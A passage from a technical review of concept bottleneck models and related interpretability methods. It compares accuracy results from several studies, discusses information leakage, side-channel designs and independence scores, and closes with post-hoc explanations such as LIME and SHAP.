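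The bottleneck probably reduces accuracy on birds slightly more than this comparison suggests, because the bottleneck models learned from concept labels that the unconstrained network never received. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicted the concepts as a side task without having to base its output on them. Its error was 16.2% on birds, 3.7 points below the joint model's, and 0.425 on knees, about the same as the bottlenecks'. The concept labels are therefore useful training data even without a bottleneck, and they may account for some of the bottleneck's apparent success on knees.

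On the bird task, the joint model's final layer received raw concept scores, which can take any value. When the researchers first converted the scores to probabilities between 0 and 1, the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that the conversion makes training harder. The raw scores may also carry extra information, and later research on leakage examined this possibility.

Only the bird model is a weighted sum of named concepts. For the knees, f was a small three-layer network, which can represent interactions between concepts. Koh and colleagues also tried a single linear layer, which is a weighted sum of the ten concepts, and found similar accuracy.

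To understand how a bottleneck can be more accurate than an unrestricted model, they analysed a simple case in which the concepts depend linearly on d input features, and the output depends linearly on k concepts. Some random noise affects both, with variance σ_C² for the concepts and σ_Y² for the output. With a very large number of training examples, the avoidable error of an independently trained bottleneck, divided by that of an ordinary linear model, is at most

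((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 1,000 input features, ten concepts and concept noise one tenth as large as the output noise, the ratio is 0.11/1.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of an ordinary model's avoidable error. An ordinary model estimates 1,000 weights from noisy outputs, while the bottleneck estimates only ten weights from them and learns the rest from the cleaner concept labels. If the concepts are as noisy as the output, the bound rises to about one half. The analysis assumes that the concepts contain all the information the input carries about the output. This is plausible for grading knees, because radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade, but much less plausible for distinguishing 200 species of bird.

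The sequential bottleneck for knee X-rays also needed less data. Trained on about a quarter of the images, it was as accurate as the unconstrained network trained on all of them. The bird models had no comparable advantage.

The bottleneck models were more accurate than the unconstrained network when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own kind of background in the training photographs, and a different one in the test photographs. The unconstrained network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training and was harder to confuse with any one of them. The researchers caution that the benefit might not hold for a different set of concepts or a different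 kind of change.

### Concept lists without hand labels

Few photo datasets come with labels for 112 attributes per picture. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues removed the need for such labels by using two existing AI models, one to propose the concepts and the other to score them.

To build the list of concepts, the researchers ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising the thing each label names, things often seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. A program then deletes phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, and concepts too similar to a label, since repeating the label doesn't explain the prediction. It also removes concepts that seem absent from the training photographs or that the network fails to learn. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, this reduced 177 concepts to 142. The deleted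 concepts included "a cat", "a coffee mug" and "the ocean", which was too similar to "the sea", already on the list.

The scores come from CLIP, a model from OpenAI that converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers. Multiplying a picture's list by a phrase's list entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score that is high when the phrase suits the picture. Oikarinen and colleagues compute this score for every training photograph and every concept. They then add a linear layer to the network they want to convert, which doesn't have to be CLIP, and adjust the layer's weights until each neuron's activations across the photographs follow the same pattern as CLIP's scores for its concept.

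The last step is to learn the weights from concepts to labels. For ImageNet there are about 4,500 concepts and 1,000 labels, so there are about 4.5 million possible weights. To keep most of them at zero, training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty made up almost entirely of the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty sets a weight to exactly zero unless the weight reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The researchers tune the penalty so that 25 to 35 weights per label remain. Without the penalty, accuracy on ImageNet rises from 72.0% to 74.1%, but the sums become unreadable. For one photograph of a poodle, the ten largest contributions explained almost none of the prediction, most of which was spread over the other 4,512 concepts.

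These are the accuracies with the penalty, next to those of the standard networks:

| Collection | Standard network | Label-free bottleneck | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 86.4% | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 65.1% | 5.0 |
| Birds | 76.7% | 74.3% | 2.4 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.6% | 43.7% | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 72.0% | 4.2 |

The source of the concepts mattered most for classifying birds. Accuracy was only 2.2% with concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, because it contains nothing about species such as the groove-billed ani.

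Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, use CLIP's scores directly as the concept layer. Their system, LaBo, gets 500 sentences about each label from GPT-3, splits them into shorter phrases and removes the label's name. It then picks up to 50 phrases per label, favouring those that match few other labels and together cover a wide range of descriptions. The final layer starts with larger weights between a label and the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for it.

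This head start helps LaBo most when training data is scarce. Yang and colleagues compared it with a linear probe, a single linear layer that predicts the labels directly from CLIP's activations, on 11 image datasets covering subjects from aircraft to skin tumours. With one training image per label, LaBo's average accuracy was 63.4% and the probe's was 51.7%. With four images per label, both averaged about 72%. With all the training data, the probe did better, with 87.4% against LaBo's 85.7%. GPT-3's descriptions substitute for training examples, so they stop helping once enough examples are available.

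Some of the phrases can't describe what CLIP detects in a picture. One of the three most heavily weighted concepts for "water lily" was membership of the Nymphaeaceae family. Yang and colleagues also showed annotators the ten photographs with the highest CLIP scores for a concept and asked which ones the phrase described. Averaged over the 11 collections, the annotators chose only 14% of the photographs. The low resolution of some pictures explains part of this, but LaBo's high accuracy doesn't guarantee that its phrases describe what CLIP detects.

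### When the bottleneck constrains nothing

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, identify a flaw in the label-free design that makes its accuracy figures hard to interpret. The design multiplies the network's activations h by one table of weights, W_c, to get the concept scores, and then multiplies the scores by another, W_F, to get the logits. Two multiplications in a row are equivalent to one:

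W_F (W_c h) = (W_F W_c) h = W h

To test whether the concepts made any difference, Tapli and colleagues replaced them with random strings such as "yeoxs" and "hboxpfschan". The model was still more than 85% accurate on ImageNet100, which has 100 of ImageNet's labels. Terms from Roman law also worked. They used 2,500 random strings, more than the network's 2,048 activations. The result therefore agrees with the proof by Srivastava and colleagues that enough random concepts can copy any linear layer.

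To fix this, they compute the concept scores with two layers instead of one and set negative values to zero in between, so that the multiplications no longer merge. Using random strings as concept names then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points. That is a clear improvement, but accuracy with random strings was still about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so even in the repaired model, good accuracy is weak evidence that the names mean anything.

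The repair also lowers accuracy, and Tapli and colleagues reduce this loss by distillation. They train a linear probe on the same backbone, then train the bottleneck both to imitate the probe's logits and to predict the correct labels. With ResNet-50, a widely used image network, this raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the probe. On Places365, the bottleneck reached only 35.4% and the probe 47.3%. This loss of about 12 points is more than twice the one Oikarinen and colleagues reported on the same dataset. The comparison is rough because the two studies scored concepts with different image-text models, but it suggests that part of the earlier accuracy came from information that bypassed the concepts.

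Better components make the accuracy loss much smaller on the easier task. When Tapli and colleagues took the concept scores from a stronger image-text model, SigLIP, the ResNet-50 bottleneck reached 90.1% on ImageNet100. When they also switched to a recent backbone, Perception Encoder, accuracy rose to 96.1%, 0.4 points below the probe. For Places365, they report 54.6% with the new backbone but no probe result for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point loss remains.

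### Choosing the concepts first and naming them later

*AnyBottle* reports equally small losses in accuracy with far fewer concepts. It begins with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a pool of thousands. The directions have no names at first. An unconstrained teacher network on the same backbone guides the choice of directions. In each round, the program finds the photographs on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, and the regions in them that influence the teacher's prediction but not the bottleneck's. It then adds the direction active in those regions that best accounts for the remaining difference. For example, on a dataset of ten easily distinguished kinds of object, the eleventh round added a direction that responds to toothed chains, which helped the bottleneck recognize chainsaws.

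On average across six image collections, the finished bottlenecks used 145 concepts and were 0.4 points less accurate than their teachers. The gap was below two points even for dog breeds and skin lesions, and the bottleneck was more accurate than its teacher on flowers.

An automated system names the selected concepts at the end, for instance by editing images to test whether a concept depends on colour or on shape. Naming the concepts last makes it easier to reach high accuracy, because the program can choose any direction that helps, whether or not people have a word for it. The result therefore shows that about 150 directions can carry nearly all the information these tasks need, but it doesn't show that 150 phrases could. *AnyBottle* recommends that a person check the names, which is practical for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands. The bottleneck also copies any shortcut the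 teacher uses, such as recognising an object by its usual surroundings.

### Classifying text

The same approach works for language. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) convert existing language models into classifiers that judge, for example, whether a restaurant review is positive. ChatGPT proposes between 208 and 476 concepts per task, such as "overpriced" or "generous portion sizes". A separate model scores every training text on every concept by similarity of meaning. The researchers then train the language model and a concept layer to reproduce these scores. After that, they set negative activations to zero and fit a sparse final layer.

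Between scoring and training comes a step that they call automatic concept correction. ChatGPT proposed the concepts separately for each label, so every concept belongs to one. The correction sets a concept's score to zero whenever the text has a different label, and it removes negative scores too. The table compares accuracy with and without this step to that of RoBERTa, a standard language model, after ordinary training on the same task:

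| Collection | Unconstrained RoBERTa | Bottleneck, no correction | Bottleneck, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| News topics (AG News) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

With the correction, the bottleneck loses almost no accuracy, and on two collections it gains slightly. But the correction uses the true label to set the target concept scores. Suppose a reviewer praises the lobster but complains about the price, and the review is labeled "negative". The target for "amazing flavors" is then zero, even though the text mentions them. The concept layer learns to score "amazing flavors" high only in reviews that are positive overall, so the score already partly contains the prediction it is supposed to explain. Without the correction, the bottleneck loses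 about 1 to 5 points of accuracy. That may be closer to the loss from using scores that reflect only what the text mentions, although the similarity model's errors probably contribute to it.

Crowd workers nevertheless thought the corrected concepts matched the texts that activated them most. They rated the match 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for an alternative in which a language model labelled the concepts of 1,000 texts. This check wouldn't reveal the lobster problem, because the texts that score highest for "amazing flavors" are likely to be glowing reviews that do mention the food.

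*AnyBottle* avoids this problem by not using a written list. On AG News it needed 94 concepts and was 0.2 points less accurate than its teacher. On PubMed abstracts, where the task is to label each sentence's role, such as method or result, it needed 100 concepts and matched the teacher. However, the teacher was a small network on top of a frozen language model and was about 90.5% accurate on AG News, while the RoBERTa model that Sun and colleagues trained in full reached 95.1% there. A bottleneck can thus match the unconstrained model on its own backbone and still be much less accurate than the best classifier available.

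A language model can also have a concept bottleneck partway through. *Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) takes the internal state of a small language model, a list of 384 numbers, and measures its similarity to each of 100 concepts from Wikipedia's category system. It then rebuilds the state from those 100 similarities alone and retrains the later layers to work with it. Accuracy on AG News was 91.9%, compared with 91.6% for the original model, but the two models gave different answers for about 4% of the articles. Because further layers process the rebuilt state, the output isn't a weighted sum of the concepts, so a person can see which concepts are present but not how much each one contributes.

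On other tasks, forcing the prediction through named concepts still clearly lowers accuracy. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), which uses adjectives as concepts to detect both hate speech and replies to it, says that some information is inevitably lost when a fixed set of concepts replaces a text. Some of its models beat a fine-tuned language model on four of five collections, but it attributes this improvement to text embeddings that supply information beyond the concepts. Those models are therefore not strict bottlenecks.

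### Generating text

A model that writes text chooses each next word from a vocabulary of many thousands, and no short list of concepts determines that choice. Sun and colleagues therefore relax the bottleneck in their text generator, which is built on the eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3. Its final layer receives both the named concepts and a second set of neurons that have no names.

The final layer could use only the unnamed neurons. To prevent this, the researchers trained a small classifier to detect the concepts in those neurons, while training the neurons to keep the classifier from doing better than chance. They then set one concept to a high value and checked whether the generated text changed to match. For news topics, it did 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the extra training.

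Sun and colleagues judged the quality of the generated text by its perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. For Yelp reviews it was 13.0, against 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3. For news it was 18.3 against 12.5, and for encyclopedia entries 37.6 against 41.5. They consider these values similar, since clumsy text can score around 500. But this test measures only how fluent the samples are, not how well the model predicts real text, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost.

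The named part was also tiny, consisting only of each collection's labels, such as world, sport, business and technology for news. Four topics can influence a text's general direction, but the unnamed neurons must supply nearly everything else. Madsen and colleagues note that concept bottlenecks have since spread to models of proteins and single cells, which are all much smaller than their own language model and use far fewer concepts.

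### Why proponents accept the price

Supporters of strict bottlenecks acknowledge that words can't capture everything. Oikarinen and colleagues list missing concepts among the causes of their model's errors, such as mistaking a barn spider for a European garden spider. They note that telling two species of snake apart may depend on fine patterns that are hard to put into words. They also recommend labelling concepts by hand in specialised fields such as medicine, where CLIP is less reliable. This brings back the work of labelling, which Koh and colleagues think can be reasonable because a doctor who is already examining an X-ray can note a few features with little extra effort, while obtaining another X-ray means another procedure for a patient.

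In return, an engineer can trace an error to particular concept scores or weights. When the label-free model classified a kitchen strainer as a "poke bonnet", its explanation showed a high score for "a hat", and setting that score to zero produced the right answer. If the scores are correct and the label is still wrong, the weights are at fault. Oikarinen and colleagues found five such errors on ImageNet and changed ten weights to fix them. Across the validation photographs, these changes corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. The net gain is tiny, but an engineer could hardly make such a targeted repair by hand in an ordinary network.

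One could instead train the network freely and look for the concepts afterwards. Koh and colleagues tried this with linear probes on their unconstrained bird network. The probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. Even with accurate probes, they would not have known how to change one concept in the network without changing others.

Proponents also object to recovering the lost accuracy by adding a few unnamed neurons, because these can make corrections to the concept scores less effective. If the radiologist deletes a bone spur from the scores while a second path through the unnamed neurons still carries traces of it, the grade may not change as it should. Yang and colleagues argue that such a path in effect combines the concept model with an ordinary black box. They prefer their strict model, even though it was 69.1% accurate on CIFAR-100,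 compared with 69.9% for an earlier bottleneck with an unnamed path.

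## The view that part of the prediction should stay unnamed

Some researchers accept that a list of named concepts can't include everything a good prediction needs, so they add an unnamed part to the model to supply the rest. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that these lists are usually incomplete, because labelling concepts is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which ones a task will require. For example, if a list for classifying animals leaves out scales, a strict bottleneck will struggle to recognise reptiles however well it detects the other concepts. Lists written by language models help only partly, since bottlenecks that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

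### What happens when concepts are missing

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect by deleting concepts. They kept 22 of 112 concepts for photographs of 200 bird species, and 9 of 85 for photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They compared an unconstrained network, a strict bottleneck that treats every concept as either present or absent, and their own residual model, which adds 20 unnamed variables. They also trained a linear layer on the correct concept values to see how well those values predict the label.

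| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Strict bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Residual model | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Linear layer with correct concept values | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

With the full lists, the strict bottleneck was about as accurate as the unconstrained network. With the short lists, it was 17 points less accurate on birds and 24 points less on animals. The residual model lost less than a point on animals and was more accurate than the unconstrained network on birds.

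The short lists seem to have lowered the strict bottleneck's accuracy for different reasons. Nine concepts don't hold enough information to tell 50 animals apart, so even a linear layer given the correct values reached only 76.2%. The 22 bird concepts would give 84.9% with correct values, far above the unconstrained network, so the strict model's main problem was probably that it detected some concepts wrongly and had few others to compensate. A remainder can therefore make up for badly detected concepts as well as missing ones.

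Madsen and colleagues saw a similar loss in a language model. When they removed the remainder, the model's score on a test of choosing sensible sentence endings fell from about 0.36 to 0.31.

A bottleneck without a remainder can recover some accuracy by storing the missing information in its named scores. Suppose no concept describes the tail. Joint training might then produce a "yellow breast" score of 0.95 for warblers and 0.85 for wagtails. Both scores indicate a yellow breast, but the difference between them lets the final layer tell the birds apart. When Espinosa Zarlenga shortened the concept list for the bird photographs, the bottlenecks that leave little room for such leakage lost more accuracy than the others. Without a remainder, an incomplete list either lowers accuracy or produces concept scores that no longer match their names.

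### Writing the remainder into the sum

The hybrid post-hoc bottleneck adds one unnamed term to the usual sum:

logit = (w₁c₁ + … + w_m c_m + b) + r(h)

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start with a trained network and score each concept using its direction in the activations h. They fit a sparse weighted sum of these scores and freeze it. They then train r, a second linear predictor on h, to correct the remaining errors.

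On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, the original model was 70.1% accurate, the concepts alone 52.0%, and the hybrid 68.0%. The 170 concepts, such as "snow" and "stripes", were too general for the task. When CLIP was used to score concepts better suited to the labels, the concepts alone reached 60.0% and the hybrid 69.1%. For skin lesions, eight dermatology concepts alone came close to the original model, with an AUC of 0.947 against 0.963, and the hybrid reached 0.962.

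The concept scores and r are both linear in the activations, so r can learn the original last layer minus the concept part, even if the concepts are random. The recovered accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts are good. As a safeguard, the concept part is trained to predict as well as it can before r is added. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that r mostly changes predictions that the concept part got wrong and leaves confident ones alone, but they acknowledge that r may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

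The remainder r can also make repairs less effective. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on photographs in which an object appeared with a misleading companion, such as tables that always appeared with a dog, and tested them on tables without dogs. Deleting the weight from "dog" to "table" and rescaling the other weights raised accuracy by 9.3 points on average in the strict model but by only 5.8 in the hybrid, where r could still respond to dogs. The two models' gains were nearly equal when volunteers chose which concepts to delete. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested the hybrid on tasks where correcting the concept scores of a post-hoc bottleneck had helped little. Adding r made the predictions slightly more accurate but did not make the corrections more effective.

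Another design, from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, places unnamed neurons u₁, …, u_n next to the concepts and trains everything together. With a linear final layer, the result is again a sum:

logit = w₁c₁ + … + w_m c_m + v₁u₁ + … + v_n u_n + b

This training does not favour the named terms over the unnamed ones. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found in *Concept Embedding Models* that models with both kinds of term were highly accurate, but that correcting their concept scores had little effect on the predictions.

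*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) combines named and unnamed concepts with the input-dependent weights of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola:

logit = θ₁(x)c₁ + … + θ_m(x)c_m + θ_{m+1}(x)u₁ + … + θ_{m+n}(x)u_n

On bird photographs and driving scenes, this model was more accurate than either of the two designs it combines. But its unnamed part also affects the named terms, because a network computes the weight of "yellow breast" separately for each photograph, and no concept explains that weight.

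Concept embedding models go further and give up the single score as the carrier of a concept. For each concept, the network produces two lists of numbers from the photograph, cᵢ⁺ for "present" and cᵢ⁻ for "absent". It also estimates the probability pᵢ that the concept is present, and mixes the lists accordingly:

ĉᵢ = pᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)cᵢ⁻

A linear final layer then takes the mixed lists as input. Each concept still has its own term in the logit, but the term is not a score times a fixed weight. Suppose two photographs both score 0.9 for "yellow breast". In one, the "present" list alone would add 2.0 to the warbler logit and the "absent" list alone would add −1.0, so the concept contributes 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = 1.7. In the other, the lists would add 0.5 and −0.5, so the concept contributes 0.4. The difference comes from whatever else the lists contain, and on bird photographs they also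 reflect the species.

The extra capacity improves accuracy when there are few concepts. With only six concepts for sorting photographs of faces into 256 classes, the embedding model was about five percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. With Marcou and colleagues' nine animal concepts, an embedding model reached 91.9% accuracy. To keep the model using the concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replace a random quarter of the predicted probabilities with the correct values during training. Correcting concepts in the trained model then improves its predictions far more than it does in a model with separate unnamed neurons.

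### Keeping the leak in a known place

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Let X be the photograph, Y its label, C the true concepts and R the unnamed information. The quantity I(Y; X | C) is the amount that the photograph reveals about the label to someone who already knows the concepts. It is zero if the list is complete. The first condition, sufficiency, requires the remainder to supply everything the concepts lack:

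I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The second, localisation, concerns C̄ᵢ, the variable that a person changes in order to correct concept i:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the unnamed information stored with the concept, Ĉ₋ᵢ is the model's versions of the other concepts, and C₋ᵢ is their true values. The variable must add as much information about the label as the true concept would. If the remainder already held a copy of "yellow breast", the variable would add nothing, and correcting it might not change the final layer's output.

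Even when both conditions hold, the final layer may not use the concept variables. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a penalty during training. The program replaces every concept score with its true value, leaves the remainder in place, and penalises any error in the resulting prediction. With the best possible final layer, the average penalty is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

where H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concepts are known. Training can't change this uncertainty, so it can lower the penalty only by making the remainder supply more of the missing information.

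The derivation assumes localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to produce it because networks tend to learn the simplest solution that works, and using a corrected concept in place is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. This is a hypothesis, but one experiment supports it. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 neurons in an ordinary network and trained the network with the penalty but without any reward for predicting concepts. The neurons still learned to track their assigned concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81 (chance is 0.5).

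The main test used the 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed neurons, enough for the model to ignore the concepts. With the penalty, this model was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck, and detected the concepts equally well. Correcting its concepts improved its predictions, which had not happened without the penalty. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in this model and the strict bottleneck. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the penalty, only 2.0 were the same.

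Espinosa Zarlenga takes this overlap as a strong sign that the leaky model uses concepts much as the strict one does. But the overlap covers only five large weights, and the 500 unnamed neurons could together contribute more than the concepts even if each had a small weight. In the ImageNet network that Wong and colleagues studied, many small terms did make up much of the prediction.

Critics of leakage object that people can't reconstruct a prediction from the concept scores if the model also uses other information. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that strict models can't fully explain their predictions either when the list of concepts is incomplete, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is more useful. The first part of this reply is only partly right, because although an incomplete list can't fully explain why a bird is a warbler, the concept scores in a strict linear bottleneck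 do fully determine the model's output. Another objection is that the unnamed part can pick up shortcuts, such as recognising a bird by its background. Espinosa Zarlenga does not try to refute this and treats it as a problem of neural networks in general.

Marcou and colleagues use a version of the same penalty, and they also let the remainder respond to corrections. Their model learns how strongly the raw scores of named and unnamed variables vary together. If a person corrects a single concept c, each unnamed variable r changes by

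(covariance of r and c ÷ variance of c) × (change in c)

With a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, raising the concept's raw score by 4 raises the unnamed variable's score by 2. The reasoning is that an unnamed variable that tracks duck-like bills should probably rise when an expert confirms webbed feet.

This conflicts with the consistency condition of Barbiero and colleagues, under which the remainder stays fixed and a concept's weight alone determines how much a correction changes the logit. In Marcou and colleagues' model, a person predicting the effect of a correction also has to know how the remainder will change. However, correcting all 22 bird concepts raised accuracy above 90%, more than the 84.9% reached with the correct concept values alone. The penalty still matters, because correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy when Marcou and colleagues left it out and increased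 the number of unnamed variables from 20 to 500.

### Cutting the side-channel off from the input

Corrections show whether a model uses its concepts, but not how much it depends on everything else. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this dependence directly. They call the unnamed part a side-channel and fit several designs into one framework, including hybrid post-hoc bottlenecks, models with added unnamed concepts, and concept embedding models. One function computes the concepts c from the input x, another computes the side-channel z from x, and a final predictor turns c and z into the output y:

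p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

The sum runs over all possible values of c and z. The default mode uses p(z | x). Bottleneck mode replaces it with p(z), which is the same for every input and can be either the side-channel's average over the training data or a setting that the model learns. The final predictor still receives a side-channel in this mode, but only the concepts carry information about the particular photograph. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same prediction.

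Suppose a model answers "warbler" whenever the logit is above zero, and its remainder averages 0.2. For five photographs, the logits might be:

| Photograph | Concepts and bias | Remainder | Default mode | Bottleneck mode | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
| B | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | No |
| C | −2.1 | −0.3 | −2.4 | −1.9 | Yes |
| D | 0.5 | −1.1 | −0.6 | 0.7 | No |
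| E | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Yes |

The score is 3/5, or 60%. It counts only whether the answer changes, so a photograph with 0.1 from the concepts and 5.0 from the remainder would also count as independent. The score can also be high just because warblers are rare. If only one photograph in 20 shows a warbler, two modes that nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree.

A score from a small test set is imprecise. Debot and Marra state that, for a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs, the true value lies between 58% and 62% with 95% confidence. But the inequality they use, 2e^(−2nε²) = 0.05 for n inputs and a margin of ε, gives a margin of 4.3 points on either side. Narrowing it to two points would take about 4,600 inputs.

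The score also limits what a remainder can achieve. Two modes that agree on 90% of inputs can differ in accuracy by at most ten points, so

accuracy in default mode − accuracy in bottleneck mode ≤ 1 − score

Espinosa Zarlenga's model with 500 unnamed neurons was 25.7 points more accurate than the strict bottleneck. If its bottleneck mode is no more accurate than that strict model, the unnamed neurons must change at least 25.7% of its predictions. Its score then can't exceed 74.3%, however well the model responds to corrections.

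### Dependence with and without a penalty

Debot and Marra tested five designs on two tasks. The first used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The models had to judge from attributes such as hair colour whether a person was labelled male, young or attractive, but these attributes are not enough for the task. In the second, MNIST-Addition, the models had to add two handwritten digits. The concepts were the identities of the digits, which are all the information an accurate model needs.

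Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digit task when the final predictor was a neural network that could have solved the task from the concepts alone. Ordinary training does not penalize use of the side-channel, so models use it whether or not it helps.

To discourage this, Debot and Marra penalise the difference between the two modes' predicted probabilities. A larger penalty weight favours independence over accuracy. With the penalty, the models with neural final predictors added digits accurately while hardly using the side-channel. On faces, a higher score generally meant lower accuracy.

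Some of the improvement comes with little loss of accuracy. A model with a linear final layer was 84.94% accurate on faces without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed neurons without the penalty, but with it the largest belonged to concepts such as grey hair, and much of the total weight moved from the unnamed neurons to the concepts. But Debot and Marra compared the most accurate model of each kind, so the difference of 0.2 points doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by removing the side-channel altogether.

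The score rose less with other ways of encouraging a model to use its concepts, such as switching the side-channel off at random during training or training the concept part to predict the label on its own. Debot and Marra also argue that removing concept information from the unnamed neurons, as Sun and colleagues did in their text generator, isn't enough. The neurons can still carry other information about the answer, and the final layer can rely on it as heavily as before.

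### Readable parts and a readable formula

Debot and Marra distinguish two properties that people often conflate. A model has interpretable representations if it predicts only from quantities people can understand, which in their framework are the concepts. It has an interpretable function if people can understand how it computes the output from those quantities, for instance because it uses a weighted sum or a short set of rules.

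Suppose a single unnamed neuron already contains the answer and a linear layer gives it all the weight. The formula is easy to read, but a reader learns from it only that the answer came from an unexplained neuron. Now suppose instead that the unnamed side-channel is constant and a deep network computes the output from the concepts. Every input to the network has a name, but the reader can't see how much each concept contributes.

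Making the formula simpler can make the model depend more on the side-channel, because a linear layer can't represent interactions between concepts. In the digit task, the models classify each possible sum separately as correct or incorrect. For the sum 7, a linear layer must accept 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 but reject 3 + 3 and 4 + 4. Both groups have one 3 and one 4 in each position, so their logits have the same total, and the layer can't put one group above the threshold and the other below it. An unnamed neuron that responds to "3 and 4 together" solves the problem. So the models with linear final layers were either very accurate and completely dependent on the side-channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate.

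This result depends partly on how the models choose their answer. If they picked the sum with the highest logit instead, a linear layer could add digits perfectly. For each sum s, it could give a digit d the weight s × d and use a bias of −s²/2. For the digits 3 and 4, the sum 7 then has a logit of 24.5, and 6 and 8 each have a logit of 24.

Readable rules can represent interactions without a side-channel. One of the five designs learns a set of logic rules, and in bottleneck mode it applies all of them to the concepts. At first this design did no better than the linear models on the digits, but when Debot and Marra supplied it with rules from a decision tree, it became almost perfectly accurate and almost completely independent of its side-channel. People can still read these rules, but the resulting prediction is not a weighted sum.

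## The view that the sum should be fitted to a finished network

The models described so far all change how a network makes its predictions. Other researchers prefer to train the network without constraints and then fit a sum of named parts to it. This post-hoc explanation plays no part in the predictions, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. If the named parts can't express everything the network does, the sum differs from the network's output, which lowers decomposition fidelity.

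On CIFAR-100, the concept-only model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues mislabels 18 more photographs in every 100 than the original network. An engineer can avoid this loss of accuracy by deploying the original network and using the concept model only to explain it. But the two models must disagree on at least 18 photographs in 100, and for those the explanation supports a different label from the one the network gave.

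Fitting the sum afterwards also works on existing networks, including those too expensive to retrain, and lets an analyst change the list of concepts without changing the network. Rudin objects that a simple explanation of a complex network must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the network would make the network unnecessary. An analyst can check whether the sum and the network give the same output in a particular case, but they may do so for different reasons.

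### Dividing the credit among input features

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a new sum for every input. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "warbler", the program divides the photograph into patches and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It runs the network on every copy and looks for the weighted sum g of visible patches that minimises

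Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the network's output for copy z, π(z) is larger for copies more like the original, and Ω(g) penalizes g for using many patches. The weights in g are the explanation.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be the network's output when the features in the set S have their real values and all others have baseline values, such as the average. With n features, the contribution of feature i is

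φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In other words, the program switches the features from their baseline values to their real ones in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when it reaches feature i. In any one order the changes add up to the real output minus the baseline output, so the averages do too. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so for large inputs programs usually estimate the average from a sample.

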